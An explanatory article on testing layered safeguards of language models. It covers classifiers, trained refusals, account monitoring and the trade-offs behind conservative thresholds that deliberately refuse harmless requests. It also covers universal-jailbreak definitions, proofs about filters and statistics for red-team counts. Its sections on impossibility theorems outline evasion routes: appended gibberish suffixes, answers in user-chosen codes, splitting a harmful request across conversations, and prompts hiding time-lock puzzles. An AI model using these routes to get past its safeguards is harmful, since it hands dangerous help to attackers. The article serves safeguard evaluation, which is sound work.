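# Measuring the residual risk of layered language model safeguards by adversarial testing

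## What layered safeguards are and what a residual failure is

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can help people with chemistry, biology and computer security, and some of that help would be dangerous if given to someone who intended harm. Developers therefore build in safeguards. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, describes these as technical measures to stop users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Developers of the most capable models usually combine several. They train the model to refuse certain requests, run separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs, and monitor how people use the service afterwards. Each of these measures is a safeguard layer, and the layers of a deployed system together form its safeguard stack.

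Developers layer safeguards in the hope that the layers will fail on different occasions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the developer Anthropic, uses the "swiss-cheese" image from accident research, in which every slice has holes and something gets through only where the holes line up. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks, which are inputs or conversations that get past a model's safeguards. Since no one can prove that a set of safeguards has no such gaps, testers estimate how many remain through red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses.

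### Two requests on their way through

Suppose two people ask the same chatbot about poisons. One wants a working procedure for producing a toxin in quantity. The other, a pharmacy student, wants to know how research on snake venom led to the blood-pressure drug captopril. Safeguards differ between companies, but both messages will typically go through an input classifier, the model's trained refusals, a check on the answer and some later monitoring.

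The input classifier is a smaller model that scores each incoming message for how likely it is to be harmful. The system blocks any message that scores too high, which will probably stop a poisoner who asks plainly. A miss occurs when a disguised version of the request scores low. A false refusal occurs when the student's harmless question scores high, perhaps because it mentions venom and toxins. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the system passes a blocked biology question to the less capable Opus 5 instead of just returning an error message, so the student may still get an answer.

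Requests that pass the input classifier reach the main model, which is trained to decline dangerous ones. Here a miss means that the model starts writing out the procedure, and a false refusal means that it declines to discuss captopril. People sometimes announce a jailbreak after getting past only this layer. When a researcher did so for Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post showed only a model coaxed past its conversational refusals, and that the classifiers run separately and remained in force. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the outcome of such disputes, but the distinction is sound, because the failure of one layer doesn't mean that the whole set of safeguards has failed.

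The next safeguard checks the answer while the model is writing it. The output classifier of Sharma and colleagues produces a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the answer off once the score passes the limit. The poisoner may see only an opening line, and so may the student if the classifier wrongly flags the answer. Some answers look harmless unless they are read with the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore moved to an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. To reduce computation, they first screen exchanges with a linear probe, a very lightweight detector that uses the main model's internal activations. On live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Errors in the surrounding software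 can also let harmful text through at this stage. In the trial by Sharma and colleagues, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Monitoring and action against accounts happen after the conversation. OpenAI lists "offline detection and threat disruption" alongside trained refusals and classifiers among the safeguards for its September 2026 model Astra, and is stricter with accounts it assesses as higher risk. A miss at this layer means that the model has delivered a procedure and nobody ever notices. If the misuse is caught, closing the account does not take the answer back, but it does interrupt a project that needs fifty more answers. After a false alarm, the student can lose her account, which is much worse than having one question refused.

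AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts these measures by purpose. System safeguards prevent people with access to the model from eliciting harmful behaviour. Access safeguards, such as bans, stop people from using the model at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the others effective as new jailbreaks appear. Under the same guidance, evaluators may attack all the safeguards together or one component alone, and interpreting any result requires knowing which they did.

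### Failure rates and risk

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful answer sought, given a stated set of attacks, set of requests and grading rule. Changing any of these changes the rate. An adaptive attack, which the tester designs or adjusts against the particular defence, usually succeeds more often than a fixed list of older attacks. A lenient grader (the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a success) will count more successes than a strict one.

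The residual failure rate is the attack success rate that remains with the whole stack switched on. Published figures often cover only part of the stack. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the improvement to new training of the model itself. The remaining 8.5% does not estimate what a user could extract from the product, which also has classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the success rate on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts was 86% with trained refusals alone and 4.4% with classifiers added. The 4.4% figure still does not account for later monitoring or bans.

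Residual risk, a separate quantity, is the expected harm that remains after safeguards. It depends on who attacks, how often, how successfully and with what consequence. In a hypothetical example, anyone can use System A without identification, while System B serves only verified businesses and closes accounts after a few flags.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack attempts in a year | 50,000 | 1,000 |
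| Residual failure rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Harmful answers obtained | 50 | 10 |
| Harm per answer (arbitrary units) | 4 | 1 |
| Expected harm | 200 | 10 |

System A has a tenth of the failure rate but twenty times the risk. It gives five times as many harmful answers, and we assume that its model is more capable, so each answer does four times as much damage. To fill in the top row, an analyst needs a threat model, which specifies the attackers being considered and their skill, access, time and money.

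People disagree about the harm-per-answer row. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including some from other companies, and reported that many of them could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the bypass counts toward any attack success rate but adds almost nothing to the risk. Anthropic makes the same point in its draft scale for jailbreak severity, using Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same output would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

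### Where to set the threshold

A classifier only produces a score, so its developer has to choose the operating threshold, the score above which the system blocks an exchange. For a given classifier, lowering the threshold catches more poisoners but also turns away more students, and raising it does the reverse.

A simple calculation shows why a developer may still choose conservative refusals. Let *p* be the probability that an exchange is harmful, *H* the harm from letting a harmful one through and *C* the harm from refusing a harmless one. Blocking does less expected harm whenever *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means whenever *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If a miss does a thousand times as much harm as a false refusal, the developer should block anything with more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful. Nearly all exchanges close to that threshold will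 be harmless. Real scores are not exact probabilities, and nobody knows *H* for a biological weapon, but the threshold still falls as a miss becomes more harmful relative to a false refusal.

Anthropic calls the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose a "safety margin", and it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin also helps against weak jailbreaks, which may get a user only into this band and not as far as the harmful material. In biology, Anthropic launched the model with almost all queries blocked. It said the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months. In August 2026 an update cut the biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define permitted and restricted content and retrained the classifier on them, rather than only moving the threshold. This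 approach can reduce false refusals without necessarily accepting more misses. OpenAI also warned before Astra's release that its safeguards might flag legitimate activity by mistake, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

A classifier can achieve a low failure rate by refusing more, so a fair comparison sets all classifiers to the same refusal rate. In most of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

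Harmful requests are rare, so even a very good classifier can be wrong nearly every time it flags an exchange. Suppose 10 of one million exchanges are harmful and a system flags 500. The 500 matches the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured; the 10 is invented. Even if the system catches all 10, the other 490 flags fall on harmless exchanges, so at most 2% of flags are correct. Yet the system flags only about one in 2,000 harmless exchanges.

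By the rule above, those 490 false refusals are justified if one miss does more harm than 49 of them. Banning users after one flag is harder to justify, because if each flag came from a different user, the bans would hit at least 49 harmless people for every harmful one. That is a good reason to look for repeated flags. Anthropic mentions monitoring for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and investigating them more closely. An observer who saw only the flag rate could not tell how many harmful exchanges were missed, since the 500 flags might include all ten or none.

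### What counts as a universal jailbreak

Most serious tests look for more than a single bad answer. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert who wanted to make a weapon would need detailed help at many steps and could not check whether it was correct. Real assistance for such a person would come from a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares it to a recipe for consistently extracting accurate harmful information, as opposed to a one-off lapse.

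Evaluators agree on that much but set different cut-offs. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, published its numerical cut-off in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compares several companies' models. OpenAI set its own in the rules of a prize competition, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

| Source | Definition or aim | Mark used in testing |
|---|---|---|
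| Sharma and colleagues | works on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" | all ten questions, at half the detail of an unguarded model or better |
| Cunningham and colleagues | works on a majority of target queries in a domain | all eight questions, at the same level of detail; more than five counts as a "high-risk vulnerability" |
| Timm and colleagues | enables misuse across a broad set of queries in a domain | more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains |
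| AISI | works "across a range of malicious requests" | no number given; accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards |
| OpenAI | one prompt that works on every question | all five questions, from a clean chat, without triggering moderation |

A hypothetical jailbreak that obtains detailed answers to seven of eight biology questions has a success rate of 87.5%. That is a "majority", and it would meet FAR.AI's cut-off if these were FAR.AI's requests, but it fails the all-eight rule. With six answers the rate is exactly 75%, so the jailbreak misses FAR.AI's cut-off too, though Cunningham and colleagues would still record a high-risk vulnerability. If the same method failed completely in chemistry and cybersecurity, the result under FAR.AI's rule would not change, because success in one domain is enough. AISI's wording could be read as either including or excluding such a method.

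Even getting detailed answers to every test question may not count as a universal jailbreak. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran in February 2025, four entrants got detailed answers to all eight questions. The company accepted one entry as universal and called another borderline, partly because the method needed substantial changes from question to question. The other two did not meet the company's criteria. So "no universal jailbreak found" can mean quite different things in two reports. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare.

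By December 2025 AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In July 2026 FAR.AI found none in two of the leading models, but warned in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, against treating that result as a certificate of safety. A developer who wants to release a model may still have to use a failure to find universal jailbreaks as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. How strongly it supports that argument depends on what a tester can conclude after trying hard to break the system.

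## What can and cannot be proved about a safeguard

A proof that no attack could succeed would make adversarial testing unnecessary. Computer scientists have such proofs for some software. In formal verification, they state exactly what a program must do, describe the program and its surroundings mathematically, and deduce that the requirement holds for every permitted input. As long as the description is right, the proof covers even the inputs that a million tests would leave unchecked.

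For a chatbot, the requirement might be that the system never gives harmful help with poisons. Proving this would take a precise specification of "harmful", a description of the network simple enough to reason about, and limits on what users can type and on what happens around the system. None of these exists for a general-purpose chatbot in the form a proof requires.

### What a proof would need

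Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers of powerful AI should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees, yet they use harmful chatbot advice as an example of something hard to specify. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, including who reads it. A paragraph on how a snake toxin lowers blood pressure teaches a pharmacy student but might also give a poisoner a missing step. Requiring only that the system never give advice it "believes" to be harmful does not help much, because it is also difficult to determine what a neural network believes.

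A developer could replace harm with something measurable, such as "the output classifier's score stays below 0.5". This is precise, but a proof would then be about the score rather than harm. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A score may track harm well in ordinary conversations and fail when an attacker searches for harmful text that scores low.

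The network is a well-defined mathematical function, so proofs about it are possible in principle. They are difficult because the network has billions of learned parameters and no design. A programmer verifying a sorting routine can rely on the reason each line is there, but there are no comparable reasons behind a trained network's parameters. Methods for verifying neural networks exist, but they often handle only restricted kinds of network. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees require a great deal of highly specialised work even for fairly simple properties of ordinary software.

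Every model has a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible inputs is finite, but there are far too many to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, someone could add any of about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token strings to the end of a single request. A model's surroundings are even harder to bound because they include other people. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, considers trying to prove that a chatbot's answers will not misinform anyone. The reader might post an answer on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so it isn't clear whose minds the mathematical description should cover.

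### A guarantee about added text

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, obtained a guarantee by proving a much narrower claim. Their result is a form of certified robustness, a proof that no change of a stated kind and size can defeat the system's decision. Here, the change is adding tokens to a harmful request. Some automated attacks of the time did this by appending what looked like gibberish to a request that the model would otherwise have refused.

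The method, erase-and-check, works with any filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. In its simplest version, it runs the filter on the whole prompt, then erases up to *d* tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter again after each erasure. If the filter flags any of these versions, the system blocks the prompt.

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the filter flags a harmful request *P* when it arrives alone, and an attacker adds a suffix *α* of at most *d* tokens. At some point the procedure will have erased exactly the tokens in *α*. What is left is *P*, which the filter flags, so the system blocks the prompt. The attacker's skill makes no difference, and the proof needs no description of the network inside the filter. Averaged over a set of harmful requests, the result is:

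detection rate of erase-and-check on *P* + *α* ≥ detection rate of the filter on *P*, for every *α* of at most *d* tokens.

The guarantee extends to tokens added elsewhere, but the procedure must then try many more erasures. The table gives the number of filter runs for a prompt that is 100 tokens long as received.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Runs of the filter |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 at the end | 21 |
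| One block of up to 20, anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 2, anywhere and not necessarily together | 5,051 |
| Up to 6, anywhere and not necessarily together | about 1.27 billion |

The 21 runs are the original prompt and 20 shortened versions. The 5,051 runs are the original, 100 versions with one token missing, and 4,950 with two missing. Kumar and colleagues measured the same growth in running time. With the faster of their two filters, based on a small language model called DistilBERT, the average safe prompt took 0.32 seconds to check when they allowed two scattered erasures and 28 seconds when they allowed six.

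Each extra run is also another chance to flag a harmless prompt. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the system passed 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2, a general-purpose model from Meta, as the filter, and 98% using DistilBERT. A false refusal rate of 2% or 3% is twenty to thirty times the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues set for their classifiers, although the prompts were different. Training can limit false refusals. Kumar and colleagues trained the DistilBERT filter to treat fragments of safe prompts as safe, and it still passed 99.2% of safe prompts with six scattered erasures.

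The right-hand side of the inequality is a measurement. Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 harmful prompts from a public collection, and DistilBERT caught all of the 120 that Kumar and colleagues had kept out of its training. The proof carries those figures over to the same prompts with text added. It cannot tell anyone how the filter would do on other requests. A filter that misses 1% of such prompts would still catch 120 out of 120 about three times in ten, so even the perfect score leaves room for misses. (Statistical certificates such as C3LLM, which bound a failure rate from samples, belong with measurement for the same reason.)

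The certificate also depends on the original request appearing word for word inside the attacker's prompt. If the attacker rewords it, translates it or spreads it over several messages, erasing tokens might not recover anything the filter would flag. The guarantee is still useful within these limits, because an automated attack cut the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero with only 12 added tokens when the filter ran on the prompt alone. Kumar and colleagues also tried running the filter on a random 30% of the shortened versions. This caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each, but it has no certificate, so a better attack might lower the detection rate further.

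### Proofs that filters must fail

Other researchers have tried to prove that certain safeguards cannot work. No one has shown their theorems to be wrong, but the theorems rest on assumptions that matter a great deal when an attacker has limited skill, time and access.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) study filters that block text by its meaning rather than by, say, a list of banned words. They begin with Rice's theorem, which establishes that no general procedure can read an arbitrary program and determine whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. Chatbots both receive and write programs, so no filter can correctly judge every such program by what it would do.

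The theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly cover real computers and texts of limited length. They point to malware detection as evidence that the problem remains hard in practice. But the theorem gives no error rate, and it doesn't rule out a filter that blocks every program it cannot clearly recognise as safe. Such a filter will make mistakes, but all of them can be false refusals.

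Their next theorem does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose a model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code a user specifies, and the user can decode the result. The coded answer is then just as harmful as the plain one. If a filter has access only to the output, not the code, it can't rule out that an innocent-looking text is a coded harmful answer, because some code would turn a harmful text into that one. A filter that must block anything that might be a coded harmful answer therefore has to block everything.

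This standard is very demanding because it treats any possibility of a code, however unlikely, as grounds for blocking. A filter that also receives the user's request, such as the exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues, can look for the instruction to use a code. The attacker also needs the model to encode a long technical answer without errors. Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2023 that models often made arithmetic mistakes but that attached tools could make up for this. Models have improved a lot since then, so error-free encoding is probably more realistic now.

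Glukhov and colleagues also describe a problem that no filter on single answers can solve. A user can request several harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful. The filter correctly passes each piece, so even a proof that every answer is harmless would not establish that the answers are harmless in combination.

The user has to know which pieces to ask for and how to fit them together, or get the model to explain it. The non-expert Sharma and colleagues worry about will struggle to do this. An expert could do it more easily but probably has less to gain. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the matter as a security problem and use access controls and user monitoring, both of which now appear in safeguard stacks.

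#### Trained refusals

Trained refusals are the subject of Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, with weight *α* on the badly behaved one. Training makes *α* very small. A prompt then changes the weights in the way that evidence changes beliefs, so text typical of the badly behaved part makes the model more likely to continue in the same manner. Let *β* measure how strongly each such sentence favours the badly behaved part. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of about

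(1/*β*) × (log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4)

sentences will make the whole model behave nearly as badly as its bad part, where *ε* is the remaining gap.

This is worrying because the number of sentences an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as *α* shrinks. With *α* at two in a billion, *β* at 5 and *ε* at 0.01, the formula gives about five sentences. These values of *α* and *β* lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for models in Meta's LLaMA family. If better training makes *α* a million times smaller, the attacker needs only about three more sentences.

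The result depends on the mixture describing the model well. The theorem requires a part that behaves badly whatever the prompt and differs enough from the rest, which is a stronger condition than giving almost any text at least a tiny probability, as language models do. Nobody can extract such a part from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 to behave badly and used those instead. They tested traits such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration. Getting a model to sound disagreeable is very different from getting an accurate procedure for making a toxin, which the model may not have learned.

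The theorem also concerns the model without its classifiers, and an attacker has to find the prompt and fit it into the model's input. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limits on prompt length could therefore protect a model in theory. A fixed protective instruction at the start of every conversation lengthens the prompt an attacker needs, roughly in proportion to the instruction's own length, and the model's refusals during a conversation also make the attack harder. With the numbers above, however, a length limit tight enough to protect the model would ruin the product for everyone else.

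*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest reward that alignment training can achieve for a given amount of change from the original model. It reports that a common technique, generating several answers and choosing the best, comes close to this limit. The limit helps a developer judge a training method, but it does not bound how badly the model can respond to the worst prompt, because a model can score well on average and still fail badly on rare inputs.

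#### Filters weaker than the model

The most recent of the impossibility results comes from cryptography. A filter usually has to use less compute than the model it protects, and *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) exploits this difference with a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a fixed amount of time to solve. In the standard construction, the solver must square a number many times, one after another, and extra computers do not speed this up. The creator can take a shortcut by using a secret.

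In the proof, an adversary locks a harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle and hides the puzzle in a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has time to solve the puzzle and then obeys the request, but the filter doesn't, and without the solution it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. So if time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model that cannot be protected by any prompt filter that runs much faster than it does.

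Ball and colleagues designed the model in this proof specifically for it. The model searches its prompts for hidden puzzles, solves them and follows whatever instructions it finds. They concede that this behaviour may be contrived. Someone with an ordinary account cannot install it in a commercial chatbot, so the theorem sets no minimum on how often a safeguard would fail against such a person. In two stronger versions of the theorem, filters with far more computing time also fail, but the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key.

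Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, even when the filter is more powerful than the model. For this result they assume that harm is difficult to recognise, and they note that output filters are trivial to build when harmful answers are easy to identify. A good classifier can probably recognise instructions that a novice can follow, unless the novice has a way of decoding them later. The theorem seems to fit another of the paper's examples much better, a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

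Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but their theorems show only that no such filter works for every possible model. They answer the objection that the result is artificial by arguing that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone used them. In 2016, attackers took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed only theoretical. This is a good reason not to ignore the result, but it doesn't show that filters on real models will fail in this way.

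The theorem about prompt filters also assumes that the filter cannot access the model's internals. The linear probe that Cunningham and colleagues use reads those internals, so it can use computation that the model has already done. The time-lock argument therefore doesn't directly apply to such probes, though they may fail for other reasons. Ball and colleagues themselves make a similar point when they say that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment.

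### The case for demanding proof

These theorems rule out a perfect judge of arbitrary text, programs or models, but it may still be possible to build a more restricted system with provable properties. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that dangerous AI should meet that standard.

Dalrymple and colleagues begin with the weakness of testing. Red teamers can find failures, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist, and someone more skilled may find one later. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They note that society already demands strong evidence of safety for aircraft and nuclear plants, and they see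 no reason to require less for an AI system that could do as much damage.

The design they propose also avoids the hardest part of verification, which is understanding the network. A separate verifier lets the AI's output through only with a proof that the output satisfies a safety specification, given a mathematical model of the world. An untrusted AI could write the proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it, although finding it may be extremely hard. Once a community has built a good specification and world model, it can reuse them for each new AI system, whereas it has to repeat a large testing campaign every time.

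Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods from 0 to 10. Unsystematic testing is at level 1 and automated red teaming is at level 4. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the tester knows how much of the space of possibilities remains unexamined. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure.

Dickson replies that a proof covers symbols, not the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that the code was free of certain bugs, but it could not rule out a faulty transistor or a bad landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

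Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a proof relying on a world model and a specification shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather work out the threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how errors in the world model can weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that minimum is about 37%.

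*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the paper's co-authors, answers both critics. A useful world model can be vague so long as everything it implies is true. For example, a model that establishes only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting the temperature, could be enough for a safety proof. A guarantee can also be probabilistic, such as a proof that the chance of failure is at most 1%. A monitor can watch for observations that contradict the model and switch the system to a simpler backup if it detects any.

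This answer works well for a machine whose dangerous states engineers can list, but much less well for a general chatbot. A vague specification can be kept safe by allowing a margin when it concerns temperature, but when it concerns harmful text, the system has to refuse everything that the verifier cannot prove harmless. Glukhov and colleagues describe a system of roughly this kind, which permits only inputs and outputs from a list approved in advance. It would be very safe, but the pharmacy student could ask only the questions on that list.

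DNA synthesis shows where the two sides differ. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, this is a claim about software and hardware, and proving it seems an achievable engineering project. They also propose a system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below some bound. Dickson objects that this would require predicting what a new virus does to a human body. In 2022, leading researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. A conservative model might need far less detail, but nobody has said what it would contain, so this broader proposal remains an ambition for now.

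### Which properties are within reach

The same division applies to a safeguard stack. Much of a stack is ordinary software that passes messages between components, checks passwords and stops answers. Developers can specify what that software must do without defining harm. The statements in the upper part of this table either describe such software or, like the one about erase-and-check, take the filter's decisions as given.

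| Statement | Open to proof? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer passes through the output classifier before the user receives it | Yes | The hardware works, and the running code is the verified code |
| Once the classifier flags an answer, the user receives no more of it | Yes | The same |
| Nobody can use a closed account | Yes | The same; the person may open a new account |
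| Adding up to *d* tokens cannot hide a request that the filter catches on its own | Yes | The measured detection rate on unaltered requests |
| The classifier flags every dangerous answer | No | A formal definition of "dangerous" |
| No universal jailbreak exists | No | A search through all possible prompts, or a tractable description of the model |
| Harmless answers never add up to a harmful whole | No | What the user already knows and can find elsewhere |

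A "no" here means that no known method comes close to proving the statement for a general-purpose chatbot. Anthropic's view that complete robustness is probably impossible is also a judgment rather than a theorem. A "yes" means that the statement is precise enough to prove with existing methods, not that a developer has proved it. Verified software can still fail for reasons the proof doesn't cover. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by tampering with the hardware.

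The provable statements are worth proving even if they look obvious, because simple faults occur in real stacks. In the trial by Sharma and colleagues, an implementation error let extra tokens through, and a proof of the second statement in the table would have ruled it out.

A proof that every answer passes through a classifier makes the classifier's test results easier to interpret. Suppose the classifier misses 0.1% of harmful answers, and 1% of traffic reaches users by a forgotten route that bypasses it. If harmful requests are spread evenly across traffic, users receive about 1.1% of the harmful answers that the model produces, eleven times what a test of the classifier would suggest. An attacker who discovers the route can use it every time. The proof rules out such a route, but the developer still has to measure how often the classifier misses harmful answers.

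## What a small number of failures can establish

The simplest way to measure how often a safeguard stack fails is to send it harmful requests and count the harmful answers. With a good stack, the count is often zero. But a system that fails once in a thousand attempts on average also has about a 90% chance of no failures in a hundred attempts, so the tester has to work out which failure rates a count of zero rules out.

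### No failures in *n* attempts

Suppose every attempt obtains a harmful answer with the same probability *p*, whatever happened on the other attempts. The chance that all *n* attempts come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If the true failure rate were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would have turned up at least one failure. Statisticians therefore call this value a 95% upper confidence bound. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the bound is about 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

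| Clean attempts | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 120 | 2.47% | 2.5% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million | one in a million |

Three hundred attempts without a failure are therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but poor evidence that it is much lower, because a system with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass the same test 74% of the time. The DistilBERT filter of Kumar and colleagues caught 120 out of 120, so the upper bound on its miss rate is about 2.5%. Each tenfold improvement in the bound takes ten times as many attempts, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million attempts without a failure.

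The 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound over many tests, not the probability that this particular system fails less than 1% of the time. To calculate that probability, the tester would also have to state how plausible each failure rate was before the test.

### Counting a few failures

When some attempts succeed, the tester can use an exact binomial interval, usually Clopper and Pearson's from 1934. For *x* failures in *n* attempts, the upper limit is the failure rate at which *x* or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which *x* or more would occur 2.5% of the time. Because this interval splits the 5% error probability between its two ends, its upper limit after a clean test is higher than the one-sided bound above. After fifty clean attempts, the upper limit is 7.1% and the one-sided bound is 5.8%, so comparing two reports requires knowing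 which method each used.

If failures are rare and attempts are numerous, the number of failures approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected count *np*. The tester can then find an interval for the expected count and divide it by the number of attempts.

| Failures observed | 95% interval for the expected count | As a failure rate, with 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
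| 0 | 0 to 3.69 | 0 to 0.037% |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.57 | 0.0003% to 0.056% |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.77 | 0.006% to 0.088% |
| 10 | 4.80 to 18.39 | 0.048% to 0.18% |

After a single failure, the upper limit of the interval is about 220 times the lower one. Even after ten, it is nearly four times as high. If one developer's system fails once in 10,000 attempts and a competitor's fails three times in 10,000, the test is very little reason to prefer the first. Intervals on red-team results are just as wide. Anthropic accepted one universal jailbreak in its February 2025 challenge, which is consistent with an expected count anywhere between 0.025 and 5.57.

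### Why attacks break the assumptions

These formulas are correct if the tester draws attempts at random from the population of interest, the attempts are independent and the system stays the same throughout. Testers of safeguards usually can't come close to meeting all of these conditions, although a factory testing light bulbs can.

Nobody has a list of future jailbreaks from which to draw a random sample, and real attackers don't choose their prompts at random either. They look for one that works and then reuse it. Suppose that one prompt in ten million gets past a stack of safeguards. A random test of three million prompts would have only about a 26% chance of finding such a prompt. Once someone finds one and posts it online, it could account for a large share of all attempts, and the failure rate would jump even though the developer had changed nothing.

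This problem is milder for ordinary software than for a chatbot, whose environment includes people who are trying to make it fail. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability always depends on the environment it runs in. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

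#### Clustering by request or tester

Attempts are often far from independent. A tester might make 300 attempts by sending 30 requests ten times each, and ten refusals of the same request provide much less information than refusals of ten different ones. Many attempts by one person also provide less information than the same number spread across several people, because people tend to return to the methods they know.

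Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect. If each group contains *m* attempts and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for no more similar than results from different groups to 1 for identical, the effective sample size is approximately:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

| How the tester made 300 attempts | *ρ* | Effective sample size | Approximate bound if all are clean |
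|---|---|---|---|
| 300 unrelated attempts | 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 30 requests, 10 times each | 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 30 requests, 10 times each | 1 | 30 | 10% |
| 6 testers, 50 attempts each | 0.1 | 51 | 5.9% |

In the last row, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces the effective sample by five-sixths when each tester makes 50 attempts. Hiring more testers would help much more than asking the same six people to work longer.

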